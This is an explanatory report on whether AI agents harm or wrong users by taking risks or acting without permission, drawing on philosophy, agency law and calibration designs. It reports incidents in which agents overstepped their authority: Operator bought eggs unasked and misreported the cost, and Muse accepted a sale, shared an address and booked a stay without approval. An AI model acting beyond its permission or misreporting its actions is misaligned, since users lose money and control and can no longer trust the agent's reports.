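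Thoma observes that every rule except the permissive one, which lets the chooser use any reasonable risk attitude, implies that people regularly fail in their obligations when they choose for others. This is only a small point in the permissive rule's favour, because people often fail to do what they think they should, and someone can predict another person's choice accurately and still be swayed by their own fear of blame. The result is also about the people choosing, so it doesn't show whether risk attitudes are ends. For that, we would need to know how the people they chose for feel about a choice that turned out well but wasn't the one they were predicted to make.

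### Handing risky choices to AI

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in 13 similar problems. One agent was given the person's past choices and another the written instructions. Participants also picked which kind of information an agent should get when choosing for them, and any of these agents' decisions could determine their bonus. Agents given past choices matched 74% of the person's own later choices, and agents given instructions matched 71%. Participants picked the agent that matched them better no more often than chance.

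Since everyone had to pick one of the two agents, the experiment doesn't show how much anyone would have paid to keep the decisions. But it does bear on Murray and Buchak's idea that risk attitudes are policies people set for themselves. People's instructions were less informative than their choices, though we might expect people to be able to state their own policies. The gap was largest for those who most often showed Allais-type patterns, whose choices a separate risk function is meant to explain. Instructions written by an AI did about as well as the choice data, so it is possible to describe the preferences in words. A defender of the policy view can say that people often follow rules they would struggle to write down, such as the grammar of their own language, but this still makes the policies look less like deliberate resolutions and more like habits.

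People's willingness to delegate is also poor evidence that they don't mind which risks the agent takes, because they may delegate on the assumption that it shares their attitude to risk. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which people first made choices, some of them about risk, and then predicted what a chatbot would choose for a human user in the same situations. Its theoretical analysis shows that people who misjudge how well the AI's choices match their own preferences can end up worse off than if they had no AI to delegate to.

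Reluctance to delegate is just as hard to interpret. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports an experiment on negotiations among several parties, in which people could use AI as an adviser or let it negotiate for them. Those who preferred an adviser often said it left them in control, even though it meant more mental work. Others turned the AI down because they didn't trust it. People may therefore refuse to delegate because they want to decide for themselves or because they think the AI would do badly, and the second reason is an ordinary worry about losing something.

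Another experiment comes closer to testing whether people care how an agent reaches a decision. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday moral dilemmas, such as a parent's choice between a promotion and more time with the children. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured but gave reasons based on a competing value. Another gave reasons based on the participant's own values but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the participant's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.

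When asked whom they would consult, people most often picked the adviser that shared their reasons but disagreed with their decision. They chose it in 40% of cases, about 10 percentage points more than the adviser that agreed with their decision for the wrong reasons. When they considered using the advisers for new tasks, their preference moved towards the one that matched both their reasons and their decision. People wanted none of the advisers in 12% of choices about consultation and 38% of choices about letting an adviser act on their behalf.

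If an adviser's reasons are like an agent's risk function, and its recommendation is like the option the agent picks, the results suggest that people care about the reasons behind a choice but care more about the choice itself when they consider using the adviser. That would fit the revised version of the intrinsic account, on which an agent harms its user by choosing what they would reject, better than the literal version, which concerns the function the agent acts on. However, the dilemmas involved no lotteries, and advice based on another value might appeal to people for a reason unrelated to harm, because someone who already knows which way they lean may learn more from an adviser who disagrees.

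### Telling control and caution apart

Valuing control is different from valuing a particular risk profile. One person may insist on managing their own savings so that they can gamble with them, while another may willingly hand theirs to an agent as long as it buys only safe bonds.

In the savings example, an experimenter could measure separately how much the user values control and caution. Suppose the agent is certain to pick the safe 110, as the user would. The money and the risk are then the same whoever chooses, so anything the user pays to choose personally measures the value of control. Now suppose a computer will assign the user either the 110 or the gamble, so the user has no control. The cautious user would pay up to 20 to be assigned the 110. That amount measures the value of caution, but it would be the same whether the caution is an end or a means.

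To find that out, the experimenter has to keep the result fixed too. They could give every participant 180, tell some that it came from a bet they would have refused and others that it came from a safe investment, and then ask them all how glad they were to have it. If the groups' answers differed for some reason other than worry about future bets, that would show that some people care about chances even after a win. Thoma cites possible experimental evidence that people's attitudes to risk are partly instrumental and partly not, and warns that the two will be hard to tell apart in practice.

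An agent could serve a user who values safety for its own sake by copying their risk function and avoiding the gambles they would refuse. A user who mainly values control would gain much less from this, because the agent would still make the decisions. Asking before any large trade would help that user more.

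## Whether the act is a wrong rather than a harm

A user who wants the agent to ask first cares about who makes the decision, and may object even when the agent decides well. This suggests a third position on the adviser's lucky bet, which is that the adviser wronged the saver without harming them. Even though the bet paid off, the adviser violated the saver's claim that nobody stake their retirement on an extreme bet without permission.

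Someone who takes this position judges the act by what the adviser had permission to do, so they don't have to explain what is bad about a winning gamble or a danger that has passed.

### A nap in someone else's bed

The best-known example of a harmless wrong comes from Arthur Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006). While you are out, a stranger gets into your home without damaging the lock and takes a nap in your bed. The stranger puts clean sheets over yours and leaves everything as it was, and you never find out. Your life has gone no worse, but most people think the stranger wronged you.

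Ripstein uses the example against John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows the state to restrict a person's conduct only to prevent harm to others. He replaces it with the sovereignty principle, named after Mill's remark that individuals are sovereign over their bodies and minds. Roughly, each person is entitled to decide what purposes their body and property will serve, as long as they leave others the same freedom. The stranger wronged you by using your home for a purpose you hadn't chosen, whatever condition it was in afterwards.

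The adviser's case differs a little from the stranger's, because the saver handed over the money, whereas nobody invited the stranger in. The adviser is more like a house-sitter who is allowed to sleep in the spare room but holds a party. Even if the guests break nothing and leave the house cleaner than they found it, the house-sitter may have wronged the owner. That depends on what the owner's permission covered, and permissions are often vague.

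Ripstein's argument is about what the state may forbid. Edwards points out in *Harm Principles* that philosophers have defended many different principles called "the harm principle", and that many objections apply only to some of them. The case of the lucky saver requires only the more modest claim that an act can wrong someone without harming them.

A wrong and a harm can also occur together, and a theory that considers only permission will miss the harm. Tadros (2011), in *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, argues that criminal law has to draw on both harm and interference with sovereignty, partly because a principle based on sovereignty gives poor protection to people who lack the capacity for it. Suppose a family sets up an agent to pay the bills of a relative with advanced dementia, and the agent gambles away the rent. The relative could neither authorise nor refuse the bet, and the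 main problem is surely that they can't pay the rent.

It is also unclear who commits the wrong when the agent is software. A falling tree can harm someone but can't wrong them, because it has no duties. Peter Vallentyne's *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion* distinguishes intruding on a person's right from wronging that person, and treats an intruder who can't choose autonomously as acting neither justly nor unjustly. If AI agents can't choose autonomously, an agent that bets a user's savings intrudes on the user's rights, but only a person or a company can have wronged the user. The developer is the obvious candidate, but a developer who took every reasonable precaution may have wronged nobody, in which case no one is to blame for the intrusion. The two accounts of harm avoid this difficulty because neither requires a wrongdoer.

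### Autonomy as an interest

Joel Feinberg, whose *Harm to Others* (1984) is the fullest modern defence of Mill's principle, defined harm for the purposes of that principle as a wrongful setback to interests, meaning one that violates the person's rights. A person's interests are the things they have a stake in, such as their health, money and reputation. If a rival shop takes your customers by selling better bread, it sets back your interests but doesn't wrong you. The napping stranger seems to wrong you without setting back your interests.

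On this definition, whether a lost bet is a harm depends on permission. If the agent gambles without permission and the user ends up with 60, the agent has harmed the user. If the user told the agent to gamble, the same loss is a setback but not a harm. If the agent gambles without permission and wins 180, it has wronged the user but apparently caused no setback. The definition in earlier sections is broader, since it counts a setback as a harm whether or not anyone violated a right.

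A defender of the intrinsic account can reply that people have an interest in running their own lives, and that an unauthorised bet sets back this interest even if it turns out well. Feinberg partly accepted this view. He allowed that a wrong might not harm its victim on balance, but thought that nearly all wrongs are harms to some extent, because even the most convincing counterexamples usually invade the victim's interest in liberty. By this reasoning, the stranger set back your interest in controlling who uses your home.

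It is hard to say what you lost, apart from having your right violated. If you lost nothing else, calling the nap a harm adds nothing to calling it a wrong. For a setback to explain why the nap was wrong, we would have to be able to identify that setback without mentioning the right. It can't be the loss of your ability to make decisions, since the nap left that ability intact.

A better version of the reply is that a life may go better when the person living it makes most of its important decisions, so that each decision someone else makes leaves it slightly worse. This seems plausible for a user whose agent chooses their flat, answers their friends and decides which jobs they apply for, even if the agent always chooses well. It is much less plausible that a single trade makes any noticeable difference.

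Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't support the conclusion the intrinsic account needs. An agent that takes the safe 110 without permission interferes with the user's control just as much as one that gambles without permission. If the user gave the agent full discretion, gambling doesn't interfere with that control at all, even though the user would have refused the risk. So an interest in autonomy may explain how the adviser harmed the saver, but the harm would come from deciding without permission, not from acting on a risk function the saver rejects. A defender could say that autonomy also requires other people's decisions to reflect our preferences, but that returns to the argument from preferences about risk.

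### Acting for someone's own good

An adviser who thinks a client is too timid might gamble for the client's benefit. Gerald Dworkin's account of paternalism, as Clatterbuck and colleagues summarise it, says that a person acts paternalistically when they interfere with someone's autonomy without consent, believing that this will benefit that person. Suppose a man who is trying to give up drinking buys several bottles of whisky in a weak moment. A friend lets herself into his house while he is at work and takes them. He never finds out who did it and stays sober. The friend has probably done him a great deal of good, but many people would still think she should have spoken to him first.

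Clatterbuck and colleagues note that we may worry about paternalism whether people value their risk attitudes intrinsically or instrumentally. If autonomy matters for its own sake, there may always be some reason not to interfere with a person's plans without consent, though an emergency can override that reason. So someone can hold the instrumental account of harm and still object when an adviser substitutes their own strategy for the client's.

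Clatterbuck and colleagues cite work by Harrison and Ross on why many welfare economists judge a person's welfare by the preferences revealed in their behaviour, including their caution, instead of assuming that everyone should maximise expected utility. The main reason is a concern about paternalism, which is a reason to respect people's choices. An economist could accept it without believing that a person who receives 180 from an unwanted gamble is worse off, so the practice supports the intrinsic account less than it first appears to.

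Some kinds of interference are more objectionable than others. As Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg accepted interference with people's self-harming choices only when those choices were less than substantially voluntary. Philosophers call this soft paternalism, and they call interference with substantially voluntary choices hard paternalism. If a drunk user tells an agent to put all their savings into one cryptocurrency, and the agent waits until the user is sober and asks again, that is soft paternalism. If the sober user repeats the instruction and the agent still refuses, that is hard paternalism.

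Most unwanted gambles by AI agents would not be paternalistic in either way. When an off-the-shelf agent that is close to risk-neutral gambles, its choice doesn't reflect anyone's judgment that this user is too cautious. Its developer may never have thought about the user's caution. The user's complaint is then more like a complaint about carelessness, or about an employee who exceeded their instructions.

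Daniel Groll's *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012) is more useful here because it concerns the role a person's will plays in someone else's decision. Suppose you want to leave hospital early. Your doctor might treat your wish as a fact about what would be good for you, perhaps a very important one, since you will be miserable if you stay. Or the doctor might treat it as settling the matter, because the decision is yours. Groll thinks a competent person's will should have this second kind of authority over their own affairs. A doctor who lets you go only because it would be best for you has done what you wanted without recognising that authority. An agent that infers what its user would prefer, and acts on the inference, may be treating the user's will in the same way.

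### An agent that predicts perfectly

The adviser's bet is objectionable both because it was far riskier than the saver would have liked and because the adviser made it without permission. We can separate these objections by imagining an agent that always knows what its user would do. The table applies this to the savings example, where the cautious user prefers the safe 110.

| | With permission | Without permission |
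|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the safe 110 | No complaint | Lack of authority only |
| Agent gambles | Mismatch of risk only | Mismatch and lack of authority |

The perfect predictor belongs in the top right cell. It moves the user's money into the safe option without permission, an hour before the user would have done so. The user loses nothing, faces no risk, and gets the option they prefer, so neither the instrumental account nor the revised intrinsic account implies that the user is harmed. Any objection the user still has must be about the agent's authority to move the money.

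Many users would object only mildly, and some would be grateful. But the objection gets stronger as the decision becomes more personal. Suppose the agent correctly predicts that its user will accept a job offer, or a proposal of marriage, and sends the acceptance. The user would have given the same answer that evening, so there is no mismatch, but it would still be outrageous for the agent to answer for them.

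The bottom left cell provides the opposite test. A cautious user sincerely tells the agent to invest the money however it likes and not to ask. The agent gambles and wins. This user has much less to complain about than the saver in the original case, which suggests that the lack of permission caused much of our reaction to the adviser. But this doesn't refute the intrinsic account, because consent can stop something from being a wrong without stopping it from being a harm. A patient who agrees to a painful operation still feels the pain. A defender of the account can say that the gamble harmed the user in some respect, and that the user had agreed to risk such a harm.

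The two complaints are harder to separate outside the table, because few permissions are so explicit. Riedl and Desai explain in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that under the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, an agent has more authority than the principal (the person the agent acts for) spells out. The agent also has implied authority to do what they "reasonably understand[]" the task to need. An agent told to send a document overnight may choose the courier. If told to spend at most $100, they may reasonably pay $95 for one service although another costs $75, if they have reason to think the cheaper one is less reliable.

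On the third position, a user's attitude to risk therefore matters as evidence of what the user has authorised an agent to do, though an explicit instruction can override that evidence. If an adviser knows that a client has always refused risky investments, the adviser can't reasonably understand "look after my savings" to include an extreme bet. An adviser who has never met the client might understand the request more broadly.

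Other limits work the same way. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* recounts how Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a technology start-up, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent got him one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. It followed the instruction literally, but a human assistant would have understood that Heyneman had not authorised a fee that large.

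Even if an agent could perfectly predict that its user would give permission, it still wouldn't have permission. Doctors may rely on what an unconscious patient would have agreed to, but only because the patient can't answer, and a user with a phone usually can. Frequent requests would be a burden, though, and a user who had to approve every purchase of milk would soon stop using the agent. The sensible solution is for the user to give general permission for small purchases once, with the option to withdraw it. This is real consent, and it does more to justify the agent's purchases than an accurate prediction of the user's answer.

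There is some evidence that people dislike prediction itself. In *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, the law scholars Bartholomew and Becher describe a study of people booking trips. When participants learned that their choices were predictable, they deliberately picked options that fitted their stated preferences less well. Bartholomew and Becher see this as a way of reasserting independence. If they are right, some people will accept a worse trip to avoid being predictable, and neither money nor caution explains that choice. If announcing a prediction can make it false, the imaginary agent may have to keep its predictions secret to stay accurate, and then the user can complain about the secrecy too.

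### Unauthorised acts in law

Courts have long dealt with harmless wrongs. In *Dougherty v. Stepp* (1835), which the casebook chapter *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms* reproduces, a man entered someone else's unfenced land in North Carolina with a surveying party and measured part of it, claiming it as his own. He marked no trees and cut no bushes. The trial judge thought this wasn't a trespass, but the higher court held that every unauthorised entry is a trespass and that the damage affects only how much the trespasser owes.

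A court can award a large sum for a trespass that causes no damage. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), a couple repeatedly refused to let a company deliver a mobile home across their snow-covered field, and the company drove across anyway. The jury awarded the couple one dollar for the violation of their right, since they had no measurable loss, and $100,000 to punish the company for violating it deliberately. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld both awards.

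Land is a special case because owners have unusually strong rights to keep people out. The rules for agents and trustees are closer to the case of the saver. Riedl and Desai explain that an agent who has authority to spend $100 and spends $150 may have to pay the other $50. Agents also owe a duty of loyalty. If you send someone to buy goods for $10,000 and they find them for $9,000, they can't bill you for $10,000 and keep the difference, even though you were prepared to pay that much.

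*Boardman v Phipps* (1966), an English case, applies this principle strictly. Tom Boardman was the solicitor to a family trust that owned shares in a textile company. Using information he had obtained while acting for the trust, he and a member of the family bought control of the company with their own money. The trust had no power to buy the shares itself. The purchase earned the two men about £75,000 and the trust about £47,000. The House of Lords accepted that the men had acted honestly. By three votes to two, it still held them liable to account for their profit, less a generous allowance for their work, because they had not obtained the fully informed consent of those they were acting for.

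The case shows that judges will impose liability where the supposed victim has gained. But the two men made a profit for themselves, and the rule exists to keep people in positions of trust out of conflicts of interest. The adviser in the lucky bet passed the winnings on to the saver and so has no profit to hand over. The case would be a closer parallel if the adviser, or the developer of an AI agent, took a share of the winnings.

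Trustees who make unauthorised investments face a different rule. The beneficiaries may generally adopt the investment and keep any gain, or reject it and require the trustee to make up the loss. Applied to the savings example, this rule would let the user keep the 180 if the gamble won and reclaim the shortfall if it lost. Courts in England and the United States generally refuse to let a trustee use a gain from one breach to offset a loss from a separate one. Suppose an agent bets twice without authority, gaining 70 the first time and losing 50 the second. Under this rule, the user could claim the 50 despite being 20 ahead overall.

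American brokers work under a similarly strict rule. Their industry regulator, FINRA, requires written authorisation before they may trade at their own discretion in a customer's account, with narrow exceptions that don't depend on whether the trades make money. A customer who learns of an unauthorised trade and decides to keep it may have ratified it, which usually means they can no longer complain. The lucky saver would probably keep the money too, but could do so without approving of the bet, just as the man who stays sober can be glad that his whisky disappeared and still not want his friend to have a key.

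None of these rules refers to the client's risk function. A trustee who makes an unauthorised investment is in breach whatever the beneficiaries' attitude to risk. The rules fit the third position well, although they also have practical purposes. It is easier to prove that a broker lacked written authority than to prove what the customer would have chosen, and a strict rule discourages people from gambling with others' money.

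### Violations without damage

Claims for compensation are different, because courts often require the claimant to show some damage. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It sent reports containing the false alert to other businesses in 1,853 cases. In another 6,332, the alert stayed in the company's files. The US Supreme Court ruled five to four that the second group couldn't sue for damages in federal court over the inaccurate files, because a risk of future harm that hasn't materialised isn't enough by itself.

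The majority compared them to a woman driving home ahead of a reckless driver who is swerving across the lanes. She gets home safely, and ordinarily she would celebrate rather than sue. This reasoning resembles the outcome version of the instrumental account. The majority also accepted that exposure to a risk might cause a separate harm, such as distress, and that people can sometimes sue to stop a risk from materialising.

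Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent is closer to the third position. Thomas argued that courts had historically allowed people to sue over a violation of their private rights, such as a trespass on their land, without showing any further damage. Both sides were interpreting the constitutional limits on federal courts, so the case can't settle whether risk is a harm in a moral sense. Still, they disagreed about violated rights, and neither side suggested that the answer might depend on how much the people in the files disliked risk.

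The EU's highest court considered a violation closer to the perfect predictor in its *Österreichische Post* ruling (2023). The Austrian postal service had used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings from social and demographic data, so that parties could target their advertising. Without one man's consent, it inferred that he had a strong affinity with a particular party. It didn't pass the inference on, but he was upset and sought €1,000 in compensation. The court ruled that breaking the EU's data protection law does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The person must have suffered damage, which can be non-material and need not reach any threshold of seriousness.

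Under this ruling, a company that makes an unlawful prediction about someone has violated their rights, but it owes them compensation only if they suffer damage as a result. Regulators can still fine the company without showing that anyone suffered damage. A user who was merely annoyed by an unauthorised prediction might have a claim if they can prove that the annoyance amounts to damage. Proving damage would be very difficult for a user who never learned of the prediction.

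The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, includes software. It provides compensation for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. Pure economic loss doesn't trigger liability. A user may therefore have a claim if a defective agent permanently deletes their family photographs, but will have to rely on other laws, such as contract law, if it loses their savings in a bet. The directive thus excludes the lucky gamble and most unlucky ones. We can infer little from this about what harm is, because legislators were deciding which losses manufacturers should insure against, and they left out some that everyone would call harms.

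### The thirty-one-dollar eggs

In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. To let it search, he logged it in to grocery services where he had saved his credit cards. It found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, and Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator then moved to another service, Instacart, and a few minutes later Fowler's phone alerted him to a purchase.

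Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 without asking for approval. Delivery, service, priority and bag fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, which Operator wrongly reported as $19.68. Futurism quotes the safety rule in OpenAI's launch announcement that "Operator should ask for approval" before submitting an order. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the company had also trained it to hand control back to the user for payment details. That safeguard may never have been triggered, since Instacart already had a card on file. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

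On the instrumental account, the harm depends on what we compare the purchase with. Fowler had asked only for information, so the natural comparison is with no purchase. By that comparison, he was $31.43 poorer and had a dozen eggs. If the eggs were worth $5.99 to him, he was $25.44 worse off. If he had wanted to buy the cheapest eggs available, the loss would be smaller, because he would have needed four cartons, or $23.96 before any fees, to reach the first site's minimum order, though he would also have had 36 more eggs. On the exposure version, the danger of a larger purchase could also count as part of the harm. Fowler's first worry was that Operator might go on buying.

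The intrinsic account is harder to apply. The prices were certain, and nothing in the story suggests that Operator and Fowler would have disagreed about a gamble. A defender of the account could point to an earlier risky choice, between asking and buying. When an agent isn't sure whether the user wants it to buy, asking is the safe option because it takes only a little time. Buying saves that time if the user would have agreed and wastes money if not. A cautious user would want the agent to ask, so an agent that buys without asking has taken a risk the user would reject. This is a reasonable way to think about approval in general, but we don't know that Operator weighed these options, and it may simply have failed to follow a rule.

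The third position gives the most straightforward explanation, which is that Fowler authorised a search and Operator made a purchase. To test whether the price alone explains the complaint, suppose Operator had found a dozen eggs for $5.99 with free delivery, and Fowler would gladly have bought them. He would have lost nothing, and neither account would imply a harm. OpenAI's safeguard would still have failed, and Operator would still have spent his money without permission. Most of us would be less angry, which suggests that the overspending mattered as well.

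Riedl and Desai mention the eggs as an example of a tool exceeding its user's wishes. They discuss an agent sent to buy groceries during a bird flu outbreak, which must decide whether to pay a high price or come back without a staple food. The agent has permission to buy but has to work out how much it may spend, which is a question of implied authority. Fowler's case is simpler because he hadn't asked Operator to buy anything.

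### Permissions that cover too much

In September 2026, the YouTuber Matt Robb let Muse, Meta's AI agent, handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. According to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, Muse agreed to a low offer for a keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. The buyer drove for 30 minutes. Robb was out, but Muse automatically replied "Yep I'm here!" The buyer left without the keyboard, and Robb learned of the arrangement only afterwards.

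Robb first said that he had approved none of this. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, a later Czech account, reports that during the set-up Muse had offered him a choice between letting it send messages once and always, and he had clicked "Allow Always". He had also entered the pick-up address in the message template. But he expected Muse to check with him before it accepted an offer. Meta's review found no breach of its privacy settings, though Robb said the company had promised to explain the permission more clearly.

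Robb did give a permission, so his case is harder than Fowler's. Agreeing that software may answer messages doesn't obviously include agreeing that it may sell things. But a buyer's offer arrives as a message, and accepting it is a reply. If Muse was only following the setting, we might blame Meta for designing a button that let people authorise more than they realised. Robb's risk attitude matters mainly as a clue to what he thought he was agreeing to. A seller who cared about the price and about strangers coming to the door is unlikely to have meant to let the agent decide both.

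Companies can also write the permission into their terms. Thubron, in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, reports that when customers of the American retailer Target authorise a shopping agent to act for them, its purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you". Meta's terms likewise make users responsible for what Muse does, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!* (2026), a Reuters investigation in which one Meta employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Terms like these may settle who pays, but they are poor evidence of what the user agreed to, because accepting several pages of conditions is not the same as approving a particular booking made months later.

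Payment rules make the same distinction between authorised and unauthorised acts. Americans can dispute unauthorised credit card charges, but KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that several banks warn customers they may have to pay if an AI they authorised to shop misunderstands them. In Britain, Downes writes in *I'm a consumer rights expert*, fully autonomous shopping agents are not readily available, in large part because payment rules require "active consent" at the point of sale. This requirement protects the user's authority over each purchase but removes much of the convenience of using an agent.

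American Express has announced that it will protect eligible customers from charges caused by the errors of certain AI agents. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* describes it as the only card provider to offer such protection. Such a refund makes up for a loss even when the customer had authorised the agent. It would do little for a customer whose agent bought, without asking, exactly what they wanted at a good price.

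## What each account requires of a developer who calibrates an agent

The duty of care applies while a developer is still deciding how an agent will choose, whereas a refund comes after something has gone wrong.

### From harm to calibration

Clatterbuck and colleagues infer from the intrinsic account that care might require calibrating an agent well enough to predict accurately what its user would do. The inference also requires that the developer can foresee the harm and that calibration is a reasonable precaution. The first premise seems safe, since anyone who sells the same agent to thousands of people knows that their attitudes to risk differ.

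Whether calibration is reasonable depends on how much it costs, how well it works and what else the developer could do. A bicycle helmet maker doesn't have to mould each helmet to its buyer's head if three sizes protect nearly everyone. Likewise, a developer could offer a few agents with different attitudes to risk, or have a single agent ask before it takes a large gamble. The developer has a duty to calibrate only if doing so would prevent enough harm that these cheaper measures wouldn't. So even someone who fully accepts the intrinsic account can conclude from it only that developers might have this duty.

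The inference also moves from the function an agent acts on to the choices it makes. An agent that has learned to imitate its user's past choices may contain nothing we could identify as a risk function. Taken literally, the intrinsic account would make it hard to say whether such an agent harms anyone. On the revised version, the harm lies in choosing what the user would reject, so the developer needs to predict the user's choices.

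The minimal version in Clatterbuck and colleagues' footnote requires less of a developer, because it only bars the agent from doing what its user would not do. Suppose an AI agent is choosing among 40 flights. It doesn't need to know which one the user likes best, only that this user would never accept a 35-minute connection to the last flight of the day. The agent may then book the user's third choice instead of their first, but few people would call that a harm worth guarding against.

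### Care without calibration

On the instrumental account, the developer has to learn more about the agent than about the user. Clatterbuck and colleagues say a developer can fail by being reckless, like someone who knowingly drives with bad brakes, or negligent, like someone who has never had their brakes checked. An agent's behaviour is harder to foresee than that of most products, so they think that to avoid negligence, a developer must test it extensively before release, with different levels of caution and over both short and long periods.

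The tests should produce figures that users can understand. For a travel agent, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest the percentage of flights missed, the average time spent in airports and the spread of what users paid. They take American retirement plans as a model, because the law requires plan administrators to show savers returns over one, five and ten years beside those of a market index. The Charles Schwab portfolios described earlier come with such figures. Between 1970 and 2014, $10,000 would have grown to $389,519 in the conservative portfolio and $892,028 in the aggressive one, but the largest loss was 14% in the conservative portfolio and 44.4% in the aggressive one. A saver who sees these figures and picks the aggressive portfolio takes on some of the responsibility for a bad year.

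Informed choice doesn't remove all of the developer's responsibility, though. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an investment agent so risk-seeking that it puts everything into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies. They doubt that a developer could responsibly offer it, even to a user who wants it. On the intrinsic account, the agent causes no harm of its own if the user would have made the same bets, but on the instrumental account it still exposes the user to an obvious danger.

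Calibration can even create danger. In one of Clatterbuck and colleagues' examples, a passenger is extremely cautious about being late, and their self-driving car calculates that driving 30 miles an hour over the limit gives the best chance of arriving on time. The car has learned the passenger's attitude to lateness correctly, but it puts everyone on the road at risk. Any plausible duty of care must therefore require more than matching an agent to its user.

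Matching also makes testing harder. If thousands of people use an agent with the same settings, its developer can publish a record of how it has behaved. But if each user's agent is calibrated differently, no record describes what any one agent will do next, as Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who calibrates agents to avoid one kind of harm therefore loses some of the evidence needed to prevent the other.

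### Seven levels of developer control

Many designs are possible between copying the user and ignoring the user. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven, ordered from least to most developer control. The last column applies each one to the saver with r(p) = p², who prefers a sure 110 to an even chance of 180 or 60.

| Design | Where the agent's risk attitude comes from | Choice for the cautious saver |
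|---|---|---|
| Pure deference | The user, whatever their attitude | 110 |
| Deference with guardrails | The user, unless their attitude is unreasonable | 110 |
| Partly calibrated default | The developer's setting, adjusted part of the way towards the user | May still gamble |
| Demographic calibration | Attitudes common among people like the user | 110 if the group is cautious enough |
| Menu of fixed agents | The user's pick from several that the developer has set | 110 if the menu has a cautious agent |
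| Fixed by task and stakes | The developer, with different settings for different work | 110 if the developer is cautious about savings |
| One fixed attitude | The developer, for all users and tasks | Gambles if the setting is risk-neutral |

A partly calibrated agent can move closer to its user's attitude to risk without changing its choice. Suppose it starts risk-neutral, with r(p) = p, and raises the exponent to 1.2 after watching the saver. It now values the gamble at about 112 instead of 120, and still takes it. On the revised intrinsic account, this adjustment hasn't helped the saver in this decision, although it would help in others.

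The list is ordered by how much the developer decides, not by how badly the agent may fit its user. Demographic calibration comes before the menu, but a bold woman who gets a cautious agent because women are more cautious on average has no say in the choice. With a menu, she could pick a bolder one. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that calibrating by group fails to treat people as individuals.

Pure deference is hard to defend on the instrumental account because some users are reckless. Because users differ in their attitudes to risk, the intrinsic account makes it hard to defend a single fixed attitude for all of them. Deference with guardrails is more acceptable on both accounts, as is a wide menu of agents. A menu leaves some mismatches, but they may be few. Suppose a user with r(p) = p^1.5 picks the agent with r(p) = p² as the closest available. If the choice is between a sure 110 and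 an even chance of 60 or some higher payoff, the user and agent choose differently only when the higher payoff is between about 201 and 260.

Clatterbuck and colleagues favour off-the-shelf tools, partly because they think the most reliable ways of learning people's attitudes to risk are too coarse for fine calibration. They would begin by asking users how willing they are to take risks on a scale from 0 to 10, then match each user to one of a few agents. They also argue that limits on the agents' attitudes to risk protect developers from liability for reckless users, and that people don't usually expect a human agent to share their own attitude.

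The liability argument concerns what suits developers and doesn't show what they owe users. The comparison with human agents is also weaker than it looks, because Clatterbuck and colleagues themselves hold that an assistant who represents someone must portray them faithfully. The comparison fits an investment agent much better than one that negotiates in the user's name. The practical argument is the strongest, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but it could weaken as prediction improves.

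### Whom the agent acts for

So far this report has assumed that the problem should be framed around the user's decision. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, questions this assumption. An artificial agent might act as a proxy for its user, or for someone who controls many agents, such as a designer or a regulator. Thoma calls the question of whose proxy it should be the moral proxy problem, and argues that the answer matters especially for risk.

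In one of Thoma's cases, a rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Thoma thinks that many people would choose the first, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. But suppose a designer has to settle a hundred independent choices like this at once. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. To the designer, always choosing the first looks unreasonably cautious.

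The same reasoning does not carry over to users' savings, because each user has a separate account. If an agent takes the 180/60 gamble for 1,000 users, on separate coin tosses, the average result is almost certain to be close to 120, which is well above 110, but about 500 users will have only 60. In the rescue case, the total number of lives saved matters whoever is saved, but the winners' money does nothing for the losers. The developer owes a duty of care to each user, and a user left with 60 won't find the average much of a justification. If the developer pooled the results and shared them equally, even cautious users would gladly accept the gamble, but without pooling, the large number of users gives them no reason to.

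Large numbers also help only if the gambles are independent, as Thoma assumes they are. A thousand agents that all buy the same shares are making something close to one very large bet, so their designer cannot rely on gains and losses averaging out.

The designer's perspective is more convincing when the risks fall on other people. Thoma describes a self-driving car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing the two people in another car. Its passenger is safe either way. Some drivers would stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such choices, staying in the lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The passenger's attitude to risk seems a poor reason to accept 100 more deaths among strangers.

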